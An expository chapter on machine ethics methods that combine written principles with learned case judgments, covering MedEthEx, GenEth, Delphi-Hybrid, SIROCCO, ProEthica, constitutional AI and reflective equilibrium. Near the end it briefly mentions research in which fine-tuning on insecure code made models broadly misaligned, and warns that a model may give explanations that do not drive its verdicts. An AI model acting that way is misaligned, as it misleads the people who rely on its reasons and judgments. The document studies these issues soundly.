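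## Adding principles to learning from cases

When a trained system gives a nurse's conversation a bad score, it gives no reason that the nurse could dispute. Builders have tried several ways to supply one. A program can extract an explicit rule from the labelled cases, or link a new case to earlier decisions and the professional rules they cite. Builders can also use written rules to constrain a model trained to judge cases, or include principles in the training itself.

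### Extracting a rule from a few cases

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, started top-down by programming a form of utilitarianism that adds up everyone's pleasure and displeasure. They rejected it because it can permit killing one person to save five. W. D. Ross's theory avoids this by including several duties that can outweigh one another, but it leaves conflicts between them to intuition. Their next program, MedEthEx, learned from cases how to resolve such conflicts.

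MedEthEx deals with one dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment that a health worker recommends, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a whole-number score, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for full satisfaction, on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The team's ethicist and published work in medical ethics supplied the right answers for four training cases:

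| Refusal | Try again | Accept | Right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of an antibiotic that would almost certainly save the patient's life, for long-standing religious reasons | (2, 2, −1) | (−2, −2, 2) | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Of a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Of chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, by a patient who denies having cancer | (1, 1, −1) | (−1, −1, 1) | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
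| Of safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one. MedEthEx also received each case with the actions swapped, as an example of a wrong preference. Its method, *inductive logic programming*, searches for logical conditions that hold for all the right preferences and none of the wrong ones. Let $\Delta_h$, $\Delta_b$ and $\Delta_a$ be how much better one action scores than the other on harm, benefit and autonomy. Under the rule that MedEthEx learned, the first action is preferable if at least one of these lines is true:

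$$\begin{aligned}
&\Delta_a \ge 3\\
&\Delta_h \ge -1,\ \ \Delta_b \ge -3,\ \ \Delta_a \ge -1\\
&\Delta_h \ge 1,\ \ \Delta_a \ge -2\\
&\Delta_b \ge 3,\ \ \Delta_a \ge -2
\end{aligned}$$

In words, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or give up a large benefit.

There are 18 possible cases, because the harm and the benefit at stake each have three levels and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not. Under the rule, the worker accepts the refusal in 11 of them and tries again in 7.

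Four labels are enough to settle 16 of the 18 cases because every condition in the rule is a lower limit. If an action is preferable, it stays preferable when it does better on any duty. So if a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept one with milder consequences. This single label therefore settles all nine cases of fully autonomous refusal, and the other three labels settle seven more in the same way. In the remaining two cases, the refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to harm, but no benefit is at stake. MedEthEx classified them as "try again" because its search is biased toward conditions that mention as few duties as possible. This matches the team's own answers, but the four labels did not determine it.

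Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. Two of the training cases rule that out. With positive weights $w_h$, $w_b$ and $w_a$, the antibiotic and chemotherapy cases require

$$4w_h + 4w_b < 3w_a \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2w_h + 2w_b > 2w_a$$

Doubling the second inequality gives $4w_h + 4w_b > 4w_a$, which contradicts the first. But the contradiction depends on the scale. If full autonomy made a difference of 10 instead of 3, weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. A weighted sum therefore works only if somebody first decides how much more a fully autonomous refusal counts than a partly autonomous one, while MedEthEx requires only that it count for more.

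Ethicists' judgments of cases set the balance between the duties, but the duties themselves came from a theory. A later program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts without any duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter in it and says which action is better. GenEth then infers whether each feature is something to increase or reduce.

One of GenEth's examples is a car that can take control from its driver. It should do so when the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no reason, but not when he changes lanes to avoid an object or speeds to take a passenger to hospital. If the ethicist had recorded only speed and the driver's autonomy, the hospital trip would have the same features as ordinary speeding but the opposite label. GenEth detects such contradictions. If the ethicist stands by both labels, the cases must differ either in the degree of a recorded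 feature or in a feature not yet recorded, which here is the danger to the passenger.

GenEth used six driving cases to produce a rule with five alternative clauses. One clause has the car take control to stop speeding, unless that would endanger someone. The only training case of speeding without an excuse was extreme, with scores of 2 and −2. If mild speeding scores 1 and −1, the car takes control for that too. Many drivers would object, but they can find the clause responsible.

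To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four areas. The ethicists agreed with GenEth's answers 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without that person, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. Because 60% of the questions were training cases, the test partly measured whether other ethicists accepted the labels. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to press a patient who refuses treatment, which is the dilemma MedEthEx was meant to solve.

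Extracted rules can also go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Dyoub and colleagues taught a customer-service chatbot from a handful of invented replies. After one unethical reply, its rule was that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable reply, it narrowed this to answers without supporting evidence. Later it learned that spreading a false belief is unethical, but two cases after that, it changed the rule to say this is unethical only if the answer also exploits emotions. The earlier rule already fitted that last case, so nothing in the labels required the change. The chatbot also has a prewritten rule against giving incorrect information, which should catch most of what the learned rule now allows.

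### Rules from public votes

Where experts disagree, a builder can take the labels from the public. Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) did this in *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, using 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare. About 1,200 people had given some 15,500 responses to these dilemmas, and the majority's choice became the label. The description of each action recorded how many people it would spare, with separate scores for women, men, adults, children and people crossing legally.

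In all 16 dilemmas, the majority spared the people who were crossing legally. A condition on legality alone would therefore fit every label, but the published rule also contains conditions on women, men and children. Yet when one man is crossing legally and another illegally, the rule permits sparing either, because the two actions differ by 2 points on legality and the rule allows a deficit of up to 2.

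This happened because the program looked for the most general rule that excludes the wrong preferences. Awad and colleagues also describe a method that keeps the rule as specific as possible, which they recommend for stating a policy in words. However, their worked example uses labels from an invented policy, and the resulting rule doesn't require any advantage in legality. When applied to the actual votes, the method produces a rule that requires an advantage of at least 3 points. This rule matches the majority's choices in the 16 dilemmas, but it still cannot decide between the two men, who differ by only 2 points.

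Anyone can find these faults by working through the 16 cases by hand, which would be much harder with a neural network. A builder can also remove features that should not count. Germany's guidelines for automated vehicles strictly prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age and gender, and deleting those features here would not reduce agreement with the votes. Awad and colleagues leave the choice of features to experts and acknowledge that such choices are often biased. They also note that the Moral Machine's users are mostly educated men in their twenties and thirties, so a policy should rest on a more representative sample.

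### Citing precedents

These programs need a dilemma with a handful of features, whereas the principles in professional codes have to cover almost anything that can happen at work. NSPE, a professional society for engineers in the United States, has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954. Its seven members, all licensed engineers, give opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has now issued more than 650 opinions.

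*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) describes SIROCCO, a program built using decisions of this kind. McLaren argues that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to define an abstract principle precisely enough to deduce its consequences for concrete facts. But when experts explain a decision, they often say which facts made a principle relevant. These links between facts and principles define a principle *extensionally*, that is, by its applications.

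Suppose an engineer finds a cracked beam in a block of flats, and the owner demands confidentiality. The duty to protect the public and the duty to respect a client's confidence both seem to apply. If the board once decided that an engineer had to report a dangerous building because people lived in it and the owner refused to act, that decision connects the duty to protect the public with those facts. A program that finds the same facts in the new case can cite both the duty and the decision.

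McLaren tested whether such links help to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new case. SIROCCO did better than both a version of itself without the links and a program that searched the full text of the cases. The first comparison is more informative because the two versions otherwise worked the same way. It shows that the experts' links carry useful information but does not measure moral accuracy, since SIROCCO gives no verdict on what the engineer did.

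SIROCCO relies on past cases as heavily as any learned classifier, but its labels are less purely bottom-up than a crowdworker's. The board that decided those cases applied a written code, so its decisions don't meet the last of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, which is that the judge did not consciously apply principles. A builder can learn from the decisions what the code means in practice, but they are poor evidence that the code is right.

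A newer system, ProEthica, uses a language model to read the cases. Rauch and Weber (2026) demonstrate it on the board's Case 24-2, about an engineer's use of AI. The model extracts nine kinds of item, including roles, obligations, actions and events, and a formal vocabulary restricts what counts as each kind. It found more than 130 items in this case, including the engineer's lack of competence in AI and the obligation to verify designs that AI produces. It also identified two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the work, and compared the case with 23 similar precedents. A person reviews the results at each stage and can correct them.

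This demonstration does not test prediction, because the text of Case 24-2 included the board's own analysis and conclusions. An earlier description, *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025), reports better agreement with professional standards than a language model achieved alone, but gives no figures. A stricter test would hide the board's conclusions, use cases decided after the model's training ended, and count how often ProEthica cites the provisions the board cited.

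A precedent is more useful than a score to someone who has to answer an accusation. A nurse accused of a breach of confidentiality can read the earlier decision and argue that it involved a reporter, while this caller was the patient's daughter and had his permission. The reviewer then has to say whether that difference matters. But the nurse can dispute only the precedents that the system retrieved. If the search misses a favourable decision, the nurse is at a disadvantage, and it may go unnoticed.

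### Written rules over a learned judge

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding principles to Delphi. Delphi+, the version retrained on queries from the website, still learned only from cases. Annotators judged every query, and a concern for justice affected only which queries were chosen. The new cases roughly halved the errors about human rights. On sentences that said what rights people *should* have, for example, the error rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%.

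The other system, Delphi-Hybrid, applies written rules each time it judges an action. It first rephrases the action in several ways and splits it into parts. Another model infers likely causes and effects that the description leaves out. Delphi then judges each version and part separately. Further judgments come from rules based on ten principles of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".

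These judgments often conflict. Delphi classed "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral, but it classed "mass genocide" and a paraphrase of the whole sentence as bad, and the rule against killing also gave "bad". Delphi-Hybrid connects judgments that ought to agree and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest conflicts, a type of problem called *maximum satisfiability*. It classes the genocide as bad, which would mean discarding one of the four judgments instead of three if all four counted equally.

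Gert's rules work as contributory standards in Delphi-Hybrid, because other judgments can outweigh them. The system can therefore accept shooting a bear to save one's child, although "do not kill" counts against it. But it cannot guarantee that its verdicts will respect the rules. If Delphi misjudged enough of the paraphrases in the same way, those judgments could outweigh the rule against killing people too.

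Whether the hybrid's gain of 3.7 percentage points on hostile queries outweighs its loss of 2.0 on ordinary ones depends on how common hostile queries are. If $q$ is the share of hostile queries in use, the change in overall accuracy is

$$3.7q - 2.0(1-q)$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above about 35%. A public website that attracts pranksters might reach that share, but a hospital's internal tool almost certainly would not. The hospital might still prefer the hybrid if the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it adds, and the published figures don't settle that.

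The system also explains its verdicts only in part. A reviewer can see which judgments led to the verdict and which the system discarded, and can change a rule that gives bad results. But most of the judgments still come from Delphi, and the reviewer cannot see why Delphi called a particular paraphrase bad.

### Training on principles and examples together

A builder can also use principles during training, so that the finished model needs no separate set of rules. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model drafts an answer, criticises it using a written principle and revises it. The revised answers become training examples. In a second stage, a model uses written principles to choose the better of two answers, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. The model learns from examples throughout, but the principles determine the labels. The method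 is top-down in that respect, like the traffic codebook that fixed which action counts as "utilitarian".

Later documents combine principles with reasons and cases. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, illustrates many of its rules with good and bad sample answers. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the reasons behind its guidance and reserves absolute prohibitions for a few extreme harms. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that cases should play a larger part in alignment, since law and ethics both teach through case studies.

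A reason can convey much more than a label because it identifies the feature that mattered. In the earlier example with eight yes-or-no features, one label only halves the $2^{256}$ ways of labelling all 256 cases. Suppose the label comes with the reason "wrong because it reveals a diagnosis without consent, whatever else is true". If revealing a diagnosis without consent is one of the eight features, this fixes the labels of all 128 cases that have it and leaves only $2^{128}$ possible labellings.

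A mistaken reason does correspondingly more damage than a mistaken label. For example, a reason that rules out revealing a diagnosis without consent also rules out a nurse telling an ambulance crew what is wrong with an unconscious patient. Saying that revealing a diagnosis *counts against* an action would be safer, but the model must then learn from other cases what can outweigh it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the explanation around an example changes what a model learns. In the work on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code mostly did not make models misaligned more broadly when users in the examples asked for the code for a security course. However, those explanations described what a user wanted rather than giving moral reasons for a verdict.

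To find out whether reasons help with a particular collection of cases, a builder can fine-tune three copies of a model. One gets the cases with labels only, another gets the same cases with labels and reasons, and the third gets the reasons shuffled so that each is attached to the wrong case. Testing all three on kinds of situation left out of training would show whether any improvement comes from the content of the reasons or just from the extra text.

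The builder also has to check that the model's verdicts depend on the reasons it gives. If it labels a disclosure wrong and gives the patient's lack of consent as the reason, adding consent to the description should change the verdict, or at least the reason. If neither changes, the model has learned to write explanations that do not affect its verdicts, as Spizzirri warned.

### Letting labels and principles correct each other

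All these methods can leave a principle in conflict with a label. John Rawls, who in 1951 had proposed finding principles by studying the judgments of competent people, later added that people should sometimes use principles to correct the judgments. In this method, *reflective equilibrium*, a person compares principles with judgments about cases and revises either until they agree. The person may have to give up a widely shared judgment because it is unjust, or an attractive principle because it condemns something plainly innocent.

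Anderson and colleagues say that MedEthEx essentially adopts this method, but their program revises only the learned principle, changing it when an ethicist's answer contradicts it. Jiang and colleagues admit that Delphi does not complete the process either. A program can find the conflicts, but someone still has to decide whether to revise the principle or the judgment about the case.

Suppose a hospital adds a fifth case to MedEthEx's four. A woman refuses an antibiotic that would save her life, for long-standing religious reasons, and the hospital's reviewers label the case "try again" because she has two small children. Her case has exactly the same scores on the three duties as the first training case, where the right answer was to accept, so no rule based only on these scores can fit both labels.

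Reversing the old answer would affect more than one case. It settled all nine cases of fully autonomous refusal, and six of the other eight would lose their only support. Before changing anything, the builder should therefore ask the reviewers about patients who differ from this one in a single respect. Their answers help to locate the fault:

| What the reviewers say | Probable fault | What to change |
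|---|---|---|
| They would not press a mother who refused the same drug for carefully considered secular reasons | The label reflects their view of her religion | The label |
| They would press any parent of small children, whatever the reasons for refusing | The principle leaves out people who depend on the patient | The principle |
| They believe that her family pressured her into refusing | Her refusal was not fully autonomous | The autonomy score |
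| They give a different answer when they see the case again a month later | The label is unreliable | Nothing until more people have judged the case |

The first pattern is a reason to change the label even if every reviewer agrees with the existing one. The reviewers' own answers about other patients support the principle, so the builder is not simply preferring a principle to the facts. If the reviewers accept that a considered refusal deserves respect when the reasons are secular, they need to explain why religious reasons deserve less. The builder would have to reconsider if they gave a good explanation.

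With the second pattern, the builder should consider the principle's purpose. Anderson and colleagues justify it by saying that patients should control what happens to their bodies. Neither having children nor one more conversation about them takes that control away. So the builder could let the health worker raise the matter once and require the worker to accept the patient's answer. This would preserve the patient's control while giving weight to the reviewers' concern.

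The revised principle needs its own test cases. Reviewers might reject the same exception for a patient with adult children, or for one whose employees would lose their jobs, and the builder would then have to explain why small children are different. Recording dependants as a yes-or-no feature also doubles the number of possible cases from 18 to 36, and the old labels may no longer be adequate. Nobody recorded whether the man in the first training case had children, so the builder has to ask the ethicists whether that would have changed their answer.

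Another hospital could go through the same steps and keep the original principle if its reviewers gave more weight to being left alone. Reflective equilibrium can lead hospitals to different conclusions, but it requires each one to record which belief it gave up and why, and a patient or a nurse can challenge that record.
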